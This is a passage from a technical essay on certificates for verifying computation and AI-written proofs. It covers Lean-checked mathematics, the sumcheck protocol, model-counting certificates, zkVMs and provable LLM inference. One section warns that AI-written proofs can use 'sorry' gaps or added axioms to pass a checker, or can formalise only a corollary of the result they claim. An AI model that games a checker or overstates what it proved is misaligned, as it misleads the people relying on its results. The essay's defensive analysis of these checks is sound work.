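Reflection also combines a proof that a program is correct with a run of that program, but the program is the checker instead of the solver. PBLean's checker has about 2,500 lines, which is short enough to prove correct.

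### AI-written mathematics

Many mathematical claims have no specialised checker. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, covers infinitely many equations. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of the theorem in Lean in September 2026.

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. About 45% of them came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

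A paper's Lean code may leave its main result unchecked. TheHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Xena's estimate that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

A December release has a similar gap. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. The accompanying papers go further and state that there are infinitely many such spaces.

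Users of AI-written proofs also have to look for shortcuts. The keyword "sorry" lets an author leave a gap in a Lean proof, and an added axiom can make a hard theorem trivial. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) therefore counts a certificate as valid only if the kernel accepts it and it uses no undeclared axioms. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, found no gaps, added axioms or compiled runs in the main files of ten results that OpenAI released in August. A person still has to judge whether each Lean statement matches the conjecture in the title.

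### The matrix multiplication exponent

OpenAI's proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4 needs different evidence for its two halves, an upper bound and a lower bound. A multiplication method establishes an upper bound, and it can include data that is easy to check. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A specialised checker only has to expand his formulas and compare the four entries of the result with those of the ordinary product. Applying the method repeatedly to blocks takes 7ᵏ multiplications for 2ᵏ-by-2ᵏ matrices, which gives an upper bound of log₂ 7, or about 2.81, on the exponent.

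The bound of 9/4 describes what happens as matrices grow without limit, so it needs a general argument as well as formulas. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that Rafael Pass has since found an independent constructive proof. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm.

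The lower bound, which has to cover every possible algorithm, is proved by contradiction. If some algorithm beat 9/4, it could be used repeatedly to compress networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than a separate theorem allows.

The Lean theorem states that the exponent is 9/4 over every field. Maier describes the file containing the statement as short and readable, but the proof is very long. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that all 257,771 lines were rebuilt and that two independent kernels accepted the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The formal version excludes algorithms that use division, which makes little difference to the exponent. It also omits the paper's bound for each fixed matrix size.

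### Choosing between them

Specialised certificates are the better choice when many questions have the same form and an efficient checker exists. Cutting a check from 200 seconds to under a second matters for a service that answers millions of questions, or for training that uses the checker as the reward. McConnell and colleagues also want users to understand why a certificate proves an answer, and the argument for the multipliers (3, 1) is much easier to follow than a quarter of a million lines of Lean.

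A general proof is needed when a claim covers infinitely many cases and no certificate format fits it. It is also useful when later work will build on the result, which is Szeider's main argument for turning certificates into theorems. According to slides from Lean (2026), proofs of whole programs with z3 were too brittle because minor edits to the code could break them. De Moura, who had created z3, began work on Lean in 2013.

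General proofs have also become easier to find. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI has become "remarkably good" at proving theorems formally, though they warn that a rushed effort to formalise everything could do lasting damage. A prover can also use both forms. For example, LLM2Cert leaves most conditions to SMT solvers and writes Lean proofs for the rest.

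If a self-proving model mistranslates a problem into a formal theorem, the checker can accept a valid proof of a different claim. This could happen with AxiomProver, which Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes as translating a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then proving it, while a separate checker verifies every step. Specialised checkers avoid this error by reading the original input. Trivet avoids it by using an ordinary program to write the Lean theorem, so the model supplies only the proof.

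## Computations with no known short certificate

Proof assistants can express almost any mathematical claim, but the proof may be too long to write or check. Exact counting, long simulations and non-convex optimisation have no known type of certificate that is short for every input.

### Counting solutions

The formula x₁ ∨ x₂ is true for three of the four assignments to its variables. A prover can show that the count is at least 3 by listing these assignments, because the checker can confirm that they are distinct and that each satisfies the formula. To show that the count is exactly 3, the prover must also show that no other assignment satisfies the formula. It can do this by adding one clause for each listed assignment to exclude it, then proving that the resulting formula is unsatisfiable.

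This works only for small counts. There are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares of order 8. Even at one byte each, a list of them would take up about 109 million terabytes.

If the count is zero, there are no satisfying assignments to list, and the certificate is a refutation of the formula. Short certificates for all exact counts would therefore include short refutations of all unsatisfiable formulas. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* (Goenka and Jhanwar, 2026) points out that this would put coNP inside NP and make the two classes equal. Most complexity theorists therefore expect that some counts have no short certificate, but nobody has proved it.

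### The sumcheck protocol

Interactive proofs avoid this obstacle. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced one for verifying counts, called the sumcheck protocol.

The protocol first turns the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 on satisfying assignments and 0 on all others. Georgetown University's *Lecture 4* does this by replacing "not x" with 1 − x, "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with x + y − xy. For x₁ ∨ x₂ this gives

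g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

The last term keeps the polynomial from equaling 2 when both variables are true. The polynomial's values on the four assignments add up to 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the prover has to convince the checker of this sum. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p, say 101.

1. The prover claims that the count is 3 and sends g₁(T) = T + 1, which is g(T, 0) + g(T, 1). The checker confirms that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 1 + 2 = 3. It then picks a random number, 5, and computes g₁(5) = 6.
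2. The prover sends g₂(T) = 5 − 4T, which is g(5, T). The checker confirms that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 5 + 1 = 6. It picks another random number, 3, and computes g₂(3) = −7.
3. The checker computes g(5, 3) = 5 + 3 − 15 = −7 directly from the formula. The values agree, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover claims 4 instead. It cannot send T + 1, because 1 + 2 is not 4, so it sends a different line, such as 2T + 1. At 5 this line gives 11, while the true value is 6. The prover must now justify the value 11, so it might send T + 5, since 5 + 6 = 11. At 3 this gives 8, but g(5, 3) is −7, so the checker rejects.

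Two different lines meet in at most one point, so each random number lets a false claim through with probability at most 1/p. The soundness error is therefore at most 2/101, or about 2%, and a larger prime makes it negligible.

The prover must not know the random numbers in advance. If it knew that the first would be 5, it could claim 4 and send 57T + 24. Modulo 101, the values of this line at 0 and 1 add up to 4, and its value at 5 is the correct one, 6. The prover could then answer the second question honestly, and the checker would accept the wrong count. A transcript of the conversation therefore proves nothing to someone who suspects the prover knew the questions in advance.

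For a formula with n variables and m clauses of up to three literals, the checker performs arithmetic operations roughly in proportion to n + m, and its soundness error is at most 3m/p. The honest prover's work is exponential in general. For its first message alone, it computes a sum over 2ⁿ⁻¹ assignments for each value of T it needs.

The algorithm Anthropic used to disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis also counts satisfying assignments. It does not immediately give a faster prover, because the prover must evaluate sums at points such as 5, where the polynomial's values are no longer counts. Goenka and Jhanwar adapted the method to these sums. When the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n, their honest prover takes time 2^O(n/√log n), up to polynomial factors. They do not claim a speed-up at realistic sizes.

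Their result does not extend to formulas with many more clauses. The counting algorithms first replace such formulas with others that have the same total count, but the replacement changes the polynomial. Even writing a formula twice, as φ ∧ φ, turns g into g².

### Long certificates for exact counts

Counting programs can also produce ordinary certificates, which are long but require no interaction. Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, developed a format called CPOG. It relies on knowledge compilation, which rewrites a formula so that its count is easy to compute. For example, x₁ ∨ x₂ becomes

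x₁ ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₂)

We add the counts for the two sides of the "or" because they can never both be true, and multiply the counts for the two sides of the "and" because they share no variables. There are two assignments with x₁ true and 1 × 1 = 1 with x₁ false and x₂ true, for a total of three.

The certificate contains the formula rewritten as a circuit and a proof that the two have the same satisfying assignments. A proof that every assignment satisfying the circuit also satisfies the formula is enough to show that the circuit's number of satisfying assignments is a lower bound on the formula's.

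The proof uses RUP steps but not RAT steps, which preserve satisfiability but can change the number of satisfying assignments. With three variables, x₁ ∨ x₃ has six, but a RAT step can add the clause x₂ ∨ ¬x₃, which leaves only four. Bryant and colleagues found that an earlier certification system allowed RAT steps and could accept a wrong circuit.

Bryant and colleagues tested CPOG on 180 formulas from a 2022 competition. The compiler D4 finished 123 of them within 4,000 seconds, and the researchers fully certified 111 of those. Producing and checking the proofs took a median of 12.5 times as long as D4 took. The circuits they could encode needed up to 1.77 billion defining clauses. They produced no full proof for the four circuits with more than a billion clauses, but they did prove the lower bound for one.

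Bryant and colleagues also wrote a formally verified checker in Lean. Excluding the smallest problems, it took a median of 3.54 times as long as their unverified checker, but it was more reliable. *count-catcher* (Fichte and Szeider, 2026) reports that the unverified checker gave a wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates because of an error in how it simplified fractions. The verified checker got all 91 right, although its proof of correctness relied on two unproved lemmas, which Fichte and Szeider have since replaced.

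One tool turns CPOG certificates into Lean theorems, and it succeeded on 96 of 180 competition formulas. It was also used to prove the number of Latin squares of order 8. That proof splits the problem into 737 counts, whose certificates total 7.9 TB and took Lean about 90 hours to process. The certificates are far from short, though they are a tiny fraction of the size of a full list of the squares.

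Translation errors matter more for counts than for refutations. Adding a variable that appears in no clause leaves an unsatisfiable formula unsatisfiable, but doubles the number of satisfying assignments of a satisfiable one.

An approximate count can have a much smaller certificate. The program adds random parity constraints, each of which removes about half of the solutions. If 70 solutions remain after 20 constraints, the estimate is 70 × 2²⁰, or about 73 million. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) describes a certificate that lists the remaining solutions and uses refutations to show that the list is complete. This proves that 70 solutions remain, but the estimate also depends on the constraints being random, so the prover should not choose them.

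### Long simulations

Rule 110 is a simple simulation of a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are 1. Nobody knows a general way to find the state after a million steps without computing most of the steps in between.

Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, which means that a program can do it in polynomial time and every other polynomial-time problem can be easily translated into it. If many processors working in parallel could do it dramatically faster, they could speed up every polynomial-time problem in the same way. Most researchers think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

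P-completeness is about finding the result, but checking it can be easier to split across machines. If the prover sends the state after every thousandth step, a thousand machines can check a million-step run at the same time, each repeating 1,000 steps. The check finishes about a thousand times sooner, but the machines together do at least as much work as the simulation.

The time hierarchy theorem, proved in the 1960s, shows that some computations cannot be replaced by much faster ones. It does not rule out short certificates for their results, and nobody has ruled these out even for computations that take exponentially many steps.

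Doubly-efficient interactive proofs help with some simulations. *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems* (Jin, 2024) describes one such protocol, by Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum. The checker's work grows with the number of stages that must run in sequence, so the protocol saves least on highly sequential simulations. Cryptographic proofs of execution can cover these too.

A simulation of a physical system can also be wrong when the program runs exactly as written. For example, a system might double a number at each step and drop the whole-number part. Starting from 1/3, it alternates between 2/3 and 1/3 forever. A computer that stores 50 binary digits after the point has to round 1/3, and the rounding error doubles at every step. Each step also shifts the digits one place to the left and drops the first. After 50 steps the computer's answer is exactly 0, and a proof of execution would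 certify that wrong answer.

Errors grow exponentially here, as in other chaotic systems, which limits rigorous bounds to short runs. Each further step requires another binary digit of the starting value.

Sometimes a weaker claim, known as shadowing, has a certificate. Suppose each state in a record of the doubling system is within a small distance ε of the exact result of applying one step to the previous state. Working backwards from the last state halves any error at each step, so some exact trajectory stays within ε of the whole record. The checker therefore only has to test the individual steps to prove that the system can behave approximately as recorded, though perhaps only from a slightly different starting point.

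Checking a conserved quantity takes less computation but is less reliable. For a weight on a frictionless spring, in suitable units, the square of the position plus the square of the velocity never changes. If the weight starts at position 1 with velocity 0, this sum must still be 1 at the end. The check catches a simulation that gains or loses energy, but it also accepts a final position of 0.6 with velocity 0.8, regardless of when the simulation ends. A simulation that runs 1% too fast passes because it conserves the sum exactly, but after 50 oscillations it is half an oscillation ahead and puts the weight on the wrong side.

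### Non-convex optimisation

When a program minimises a function, the best point it finds certifies only an upper bound on the minimum, as in linear programming. But a non-convex function can have many local minima, and a proof of the matching lower bound has to show that none of them has a lower value.

Branch and bound can do this, but as with integer programs, the number of regions can grow exponentially. For polynomials, a sum of squares can sometimes replace the whole search:

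x⁴ − 2x² + 3 = (x² − 1)² + 2

The square is never negative, so the minimum is at least 2, and x = 1 attains it.

This method can fail completely. In 1967 Theodore Motzkin published the polynomial

M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1

The polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is never negative, because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least the cube root of their product, which is x²y². Its minimum is 0, at points such as (1, 1).

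But M is not a sum of squares of polynomials. If it were, the polynomials being squared would have degree at most 3. Setting y = 0 turns M into 1, so none of them could contain x, x² or x³ as a term. Setting x = 0 similarly excludes y, y² and y³, leaving only a constant and multiples of xy, x²y and xy². The x²y² term of the sum could then come only from squaring the xy terms, so its coefficient could not be negative, but in M it is −3.

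The same argument applies to M plus any constant, so a plain sum of squares cannot prove any lower bound on M, even one as low as minus a million.

Multiplying M by a suitable square solves the problem. With s = x² + y² − 2,

(x² + y²)² × M = (x²ys)² + (xy²s)² + (xys)² + (x² − y²)²

A checker can verify the identity by expanding both sides. The identity proves that M is nonnegative away from the origin, and at the origin M is 1. Emil Artin proved in 1927 that every nonnegative polynomial has a certificate of this general kind, but the known upper bounds on its size are enormous.

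Short certificates for all such lower bounds would again imply that NP = coNP, because any formula can be translated into a polynomial whose minimum is 0 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The polynomial is the sum of a term x²(1 − x)² for each variable x, which is zero only at 0 and 1, and a term for each clause that is zero when the clause is true, such as (1 − x)²(1 − y)² for x ∨ y. A proof that the minimum is positive therefore shows that the formula is unsatisfiable.

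A claim that a neural network was trained to its optimum also has two parts, that the network achieves a certain training loss and that no choice of weights achieves a lower one. The weights prove the first part, since anyone can run the network on the training data and measure the loss. If the loss cannot be negative and the network reaches 0.001, the optimum is between 0 and 0.001, which may be all the user needs.

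If the loss is well above zero, the data sometimes provide a better lower bound. When two identical images are labeled 0 and 1, any network gives both the same output z, so their squared errors add up to z² + (1 − z)², which is at least 1/2. But the network may instead be too small to fit the data, and this is hard to certify in general. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three neurons can classify a given data set without errors.

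A gradient of zero does not prove that a network's weights minimize the training loss globally, because the gradient is also zero at other local minima and at points that are not minima. Branch and bound is infeasible for large networks, since halving the range of each of 1,000 weights just once creates 2¹⁰⁰⁰ regions. A proof that the training program ran correctly would not establish a global minimum either, because the program is not guaranteed to find one.

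### Games and quantified formulas

A certificate that a player can force a win has to include a reply to everything the opponent might do, so one winning game is not enough. If each player has 30 possible moves at every turn and the first player can force a win on their tenth move, a complete strategy may have to cover 30⁹, or about 20 trillion, sequences of opponent moves.

A quantified formula describes a similar game, for example "for every x₁ there is a y₁ such that for every x₂ there is a y₂ that makes the formula true". One player chooses the x values and the other the y values. The quantified formula is true exactly when the second player has a winning strategy.

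Some strategies are much shorter as rules than as tables. If the second player wins by always copying the opponent's last choice, the table has 2ⁿ rows for n rounds, while the rule takes one sentence. The checker still needs a proof that no sequence of choices defeats the rule, which amounts to a refutation. Most complexity theorists expect that some true formulas have no short winning rule, but nobody has proved it.

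A proof that a player can win a game does not have to contain a winning strategy. For example, a short proof shows that the first player in the board game Hex can force a win on a board of any size, but it does not show which moves to play. The reasoning is that an extra piece never hurts, so if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could adopt it.

Interactive proofs can also replace a long strategy with a short exchange of messages. The protocol is similar to sumcheck. For "every y", it multiplies the polynomial's values at y = 0 and y = 1, and for "some y", it combines them with the rule for "or". Each combination can double the polynomial's degree, so the protocol replaces x² with x, which has the same value at 0 and 1. The checker tests each replacement.

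Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, built such a prover into a solver based on binary decision diagrams, graphs that store a Boolean function compactly by sharing repeated parts. They compared it with PGBDDQ, a solver that writes conventional proofs, on formulas about a domino-placing game. These are the results for the largest true formula:

| | Interactive proof | Conventional proof |
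|---|---|---|
| Solving, including the prover's work | 25 seconds | 4,864 seconds |
| Data sent to the checker | 132 MiB | 7,465 MiB |
| Checking | 0.95 seconds | 5,141 seconds |

The soundness error was below one in a billion. Part of the difference in speed arises because PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python. The interactive solver solved 96 of 172 other quantified formulas within ten minutes, compared with 98 for the best of three existing solvers.

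Decision diagrams work poorly on many formulas, and modern SAT solvers do not use them. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024) therefore gives a protocol for an older resolution method, the Davis–Putnam procedure. In *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026), the checker queries provers about a refutation instead of reading it, so it runs in time polynomial in the formula's size even if the refutation is exponentially long.

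Gozon and Tian call the polynomials in such proofs "unnatural" and do not expect language models, which learn from ordinary text, to write them. In Couillard and colleagues' system, the solver computes the polynomials, so a model would only have to give the solver the formula and relay the checker's questions.

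## Proving that a program was run correctly

When an answer has no short certificate, the prover can instead prove that a particular program returned this answer on a particular input. A full record of the run would prove this, but reading it takes about as long as running the program. Cryptographic methods replace the record with a proof that is much faster to check when the run is long.

### From a run to a short proof

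Suppose a program starts with 1 and twice replaces its number with that number's square plus 1. It goes through the values 1, 2 and 5, and outputs 5. The prover first records these values. For a real program, this record, called a trace, lists every instruction and memory access.

The prover then expresses the trace as polynomial equations. The polynomial T(x) = x² + 1 takes the values 1, 2 and 5 at x = 0, 1 and 2. Both steps followed the program's rule if

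E(x) = T(x + 1) − T(x)² − 1

is zero at x = 0 and x = 1. This is the case exactly when E(x) is x(x − 1) times another polynomial, which here is Q(x) = −x² − x − 2.

Next, the prover commits to T and Q, fixing them before it learns where the checker will test them. One common method uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short code. The prover evaluates the polynomials at many points, hashes the values in pairs, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs until one code is left. It can later reveal a single value with the few codes that link it to the final code.

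The checker now picks a random number, say 3, and asks for the values it needs: T(4) = 17, T(3) = 10 and Q(3) = −14. The two sides agree:

17 − 10² − 1 = −84
3 × 2 × (−14) = −84

The checker also confirms that T(0) = 1 and T(2) = 5. If the prover claimed an output of 6, at least one step would break the rule, and no Q could make the two sides equal everywhere. Two different polynomials of degree 4 or less agree at most at four points, and real systems draw the test point from so many numbers that it is extremely unlikely to be one of those four. A separate test of randomly chosen values ensures that the committed data come from polynomials of low enough degree.

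For a run of a million steps, T would have degree about a million, but the checker would still need only a few of its values. Real systems use many polynomials and often test them with sumcheck.

In practice, the prover computes the test point itself by hashing its commitments, so the proof becomes a file that anyone can check later. Changing a polynomial also changes the point, so the prover cannot simply choose a convenient one. A dishonest prover can still try many commitments, looking for one whose point lets a false proof pass, so the chance of success on each attempt has to be tiny.

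The last step is to compress the proof. The checker is itself a program, so the prover can prove that the checker accepted the first proof, and send only this second, shorter proof. *Prezta* (2026), which describes a system for proving access-control decisions, notes that this can reduce a proof to 256 bytes but adds proving time.

### Cryptographic assumptions and zero knowledge

Unlike ordinary certificates, these proofs of execution are sound only against provers with realistic computing power. A prover that could find two sets of values with the same hash could commit to both and choose between them after learning the test point.

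Some systems also rely on public parameters that someone must generate in advance. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) points out that whoever generates them may know a secret "trapdoor". That person could use it to forge proofs, so deployments need a setup procedure that leaves nobody with the secret.

A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the claim is true. A hospital could use one to prove the result of a calculation without showing the patient records it used. This property is optional. Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak (2026) note in *A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems* that privacy depends on the system and how people use it, even though the whole field has "zero-knowledge" in its name. Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that VEIL, a method whose main theorems Claude formalised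 in Lean, adds the property for about 3% more proving time.

### Zero-knowledge virtual machines

A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, can prove a run of any program compiled for a particular processor, because it uses one set of equations that describes the whole processor. Developers usually write the program in Rust. One planned use is in the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, where the computers that validate transactions would check a proof for each block instead of executing the block themselves (Neuder, 2026, *A native zkEVM scales bandwidth, not just execution*).

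Proving is far slower than running the program. In *Prezta*'s tests of the zkVM RISC Zero, an empty program came to 32,768 processor cycles after padding and took 3.8 seconds to prove. An ordinary processor runs that many cycles in about ten microseconds, so proving took several hundred thousand times as long. The ratio is probably lower for longer programs, because the fixed overhead is a smaller share of the proving time.

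Checking a proof also has a fixed overhead. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) describes proofs that a C compiler ran correctly. The source files ranged from 0.14 to 83 KB and the proofs from 0.21 to 114 MB. Checking took 48 seconds for the smallest file and 69 for the largest. A compiler normally compiles files of this size in seconds at most, so a user who has the source code would do better to recompile it. The proofs become worthwhile for much longer runs, or when the user cannot see the input.

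These figures are hard to compare with those of other systems. Hulek and colleagues found that published benchmarks often use different programs, types of proof and hardware.

### What a proof of execution leaves open

If a faulty program returns 9 as the gcd of 252 and 198, the prover can produce a valid proof of execution, because the program did return 9. The gcd checker would reject this answer.

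The proof covers the compiled program, not its source code. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, tested 88 known compiler bugs and found that 48 could make a program on the zkVM SP1 output a wrong result, which SP1 would still prove. Existing programs rarely trigger these bugs. In 447 of 552 program-bug combinations, the faulty and corrected compilers produced identical files, and tests of the rest revealed no difference in behaviour. But a contributor can deliberately trigger a bug with a change to the program that looks harmless. Validating the compiler's output, as Alive2 does for some of LLVM's steps, could catch some of these errors.

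The zkVM's equations are also part of the trusted base. They use arithmetic modulo a prime, and an equation that holds modulo the prime can be false for ordinary numbers. For example, 60 + 60 equals 19 modulo 101, so badly written equations would let a prover claim that sum. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) presents a tool that automatically verified the equations for 61 of 127 processor instructions, while z3 verified 40. The tool could not confirm that the remaining equations are correct, though they may well be.

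According to Tan and colleagues, one such error led to a forged withdrawal in September 2026 that cost the Payy protocol about $1.9 million. Payy's own equations were correct, but the proof system underneath them had a bug. In *Introducing zkvmBlast*, Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore (2026) look for similar bugs by running the same program on many zkVMs and a reference simulator and comparing the results.

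### Proofs of neural-network inference

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company selling access to a large language model could secretly answer with a cheaper one. Running a network is a computation, so a proof of execution can rule this out. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how the provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it.

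Rounding is a particular difficulty because the floating-point output of a network can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. A prover therefore needs an exact version of the network that uses only whole numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) defines such a version for several Qwen models and proves every token of a reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop. The exact version is a slightly different model. For Qwen2.5-32B, its most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions, and it scored 81.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original.

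Anthropic's system, FlashProve, works with Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. By default, according to Solberg, each of its proofs checks a single token. Lim and Yong's method proves only a random sample of the computation. The table gives their measurements:

| System and model | What was proved | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 tokens | 85 s | 106 MiB | 20 s |
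| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 93 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Sable, Qwen3-32B | 16,384 tokens | 669 s | 477 MiB | 56 s |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | One token after 1,024 | 223 s for 24 requests | 19 MB each | 17 s |
| Sampled proofs, Llama-2-70B | 5 of 163 parts | 1,259 s | 4.3 MiB | 46 s |

Sable's token counts include the prompt. Its checker used one processor core, while FlashProve's used 24 threads.

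Specialised systems like these have a much smaller overhead than a zkVM. Proving a run of Qwen2.5-32B took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model in Solberg's own software, and about 90 times as long as running it in standard software, which is faster. The GPU time for a 4,096-token proof cost 6.4 cents. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 72 to 94 times per GPU.

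FlashProve's proofs hide the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of Sable's proofs would reveal the weights completely, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve's developers proved its protocol sound in Lean, but Pogorelec reports that they do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

Lim and Yong reduce the proving work by giving up some soundness. The provider commits to the values passed between all 163 parts of the network before learning which parts it has to prove. It always has to prove the first and last parts, plus three others chosen at random. If exactly one of the remaining 161 parts is wrong, the checker catches it with probability 3/161, or about 1.9%. A 50% chance of catching it would take 37 independent audits of the same fault. If every part is wrong, any sample exposes the fault.

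The sample must come from a source the provider doesn't control. If the provider could derive the sample from its own commitments, it could keep changing them until the sample missed the faulty part. On GPT-2, a small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

A proof of inference shows which model produced a reply, but not whether the reply is true. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer to measuring correctness. The developer first commits to a model, an auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves the model's score without revealing its weights. The score is an average over many answers, so it does not show whether any particular answer is correct. For the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model, proving took 131 seconds and checking took less than half a second.

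### Random checks for linear algebra

Neural networks spend much of their time multiplying matrices, and a user who has the matrices can check a product without any proof. Rūsiņš Freivalds published the test in 1977. To check that AB = C, pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. Write a matrix as its rows, and take

A = (1, 2), (3, 4)
B = (5, 6), (7, 8)
C = (19, 22), (43, 50)

With r = (1, 3), the test goes as follows:

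Br = (5 + 18, 7 + 24) = (23, 31)
A(Br) = (23 + 62, 69 + 124) = (85, 193)
Cr = (19 + 66, 43 + 150) = (85, 193)

The results agree. If the last entry of C were 51, the second number in Cr would be 196 and the test would fail. The test would miss this error only if the second entry of r were 0. In general, if each entry of r is chosen at random from a million possible values, a wrong product passes with probability at most one in a million.

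The test multiplies a matrix by a vector three times. For 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, this takes about 300 million multiplications, while the usual way of computing AB takes a trillion. The prover must fix C before it receives r. If it received r = (1, 3) first, it could change the second row of C to (46, 49) and still pass, because 46 + 3 × 49 is also 193.

Other questions in linear algebra have interactive certificates that take similarly little computation to check. To test whether a matrix A is invertible, the checker picks a random vector b and asks the prover for an x with Ax = b. If A is invertible, such an x always exists, and the checker confirms it with one multiplication of A and x. If A has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), the second entry of Ax is always twice the first, so the prover has no answer for b = (1, 3). The prover can show that a matrix is not invertible without interaction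 by giving a nonzero x with Ax = 0, such as (2, −1) in this example.

Freivalds's test does not work directly when a provider keeps its weights secret, because the checker has to multiply by them. Lim and Yong note that a commitment to the weights does not solve this problem on its own. But proof systems can achieve a similar saving on hidden matrices. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) proves the product of an a-by-n and an n-by-b matrix with a number of equations proportional to a × n + n × b, whereas ordinary multiplication takes a × n × b steps.

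### Refutations that stay secret

A refutation of a formula can reveal more than its owner wants to share, such as how a commercial solver searches or how a company's product works. ZKUNSAT, a protocol by Luo and colleagues, proves that a refutation exists without revealing it. It represents each clause as a polynomial whose roots stand for the clause's literals, so the checker can verify a resolution step by checking an equation between committed polynomials. The checker sees the formula, but all it learns about the refutation is its length and the size of its largest clause.

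ZKUNSAT needs a lot of memory because it combines only two clauses at a time. For example, deriving one clause from 17 others takes 16 steps and creates 15 intermediate clauses, each with its own commitment. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) treats the steps of such a derivation as one chain and skips the intermediate commitments. It pads shorter chains and splits longer ones to the same length, because varying lengths would reveal something about the refutation. Of 510 refutations of formulas from a 2002 competition, the original protocol certified 220 within 32 GB of memory, and the new version certified about 62% more. Ordinary LRAT checkers handle far larger refutations.

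This use of cryptography avoids the main weakness of proofs of execution, because the prover shows that a refutation passes a sound check, which means the formula has no solution. A zkVM could do the same for any certificate by running its checker, and the user would receive a short proof instead of a long certificate. Proving time limits this for now. If proving made an hour-long check 10,000 times slower, it would take more than a year on one machine.

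### What is left for a model to do

Sable commits to more than 100 billion numbers to prove one 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B. Ordinary software computes these numbers from the run, so no language model has to write them. If a question already specifies the program, such as "What does this simulation return after a million steps?", the language model does nothing to make the answer verifiable.

A model can choose or write the program, but the user then needs a reason to believe that the program solves the problem. A formal proof of correctness would provide one, and a model could write that proof in Lean. The general construction by McConnell and colleagues also uses such a proof, but its checker has to read the full record of the run. A short proof of execution could replace that record.

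## How much of practical computation has cheap certificates

The share of practical computation that has cheap certificates depends on how computation is counted. If each kind of problem counts once, the share looks high, because most textbook problems have a certificate. Counting every run of a program gives a different result, as does weighting runs by machine time. For example, *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2* (Herr, 2025) reports that half of all jobs on the UK's national supercomputer used just one node (one of its many linked computers), while medium-sized jobs dominated the machine's time. No single figure exists for the share, but there is some evidence for each way of counting.

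### Kinds of problem

In 2010, McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, which covered the usual problems in an introductory algorithms course. Many other problems had none, and they described finding a suitable certificate as "an art form that is still developing".

One of their simplest examples is a certificate for a program that divides a graph into its connected components, the separate pieces within which every vertex can reach every other. The certificate gives each vertex a piece number and a position within that piece. The checker confirms that no edge links two pieces, that neighbours have different positions, and that only one vertex in each piece has no neighbour with a lower position. Moving repeatedly from any vertex to a lower-positioned neighbour therefore leads to that one vertex, so the piece is connected.

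A count of algorithms is a poor measure of coverage, because nobody has a complete list of problems to compare it with. It also gives a rarely used algorithm the same weight as sorting.

### Number of calls

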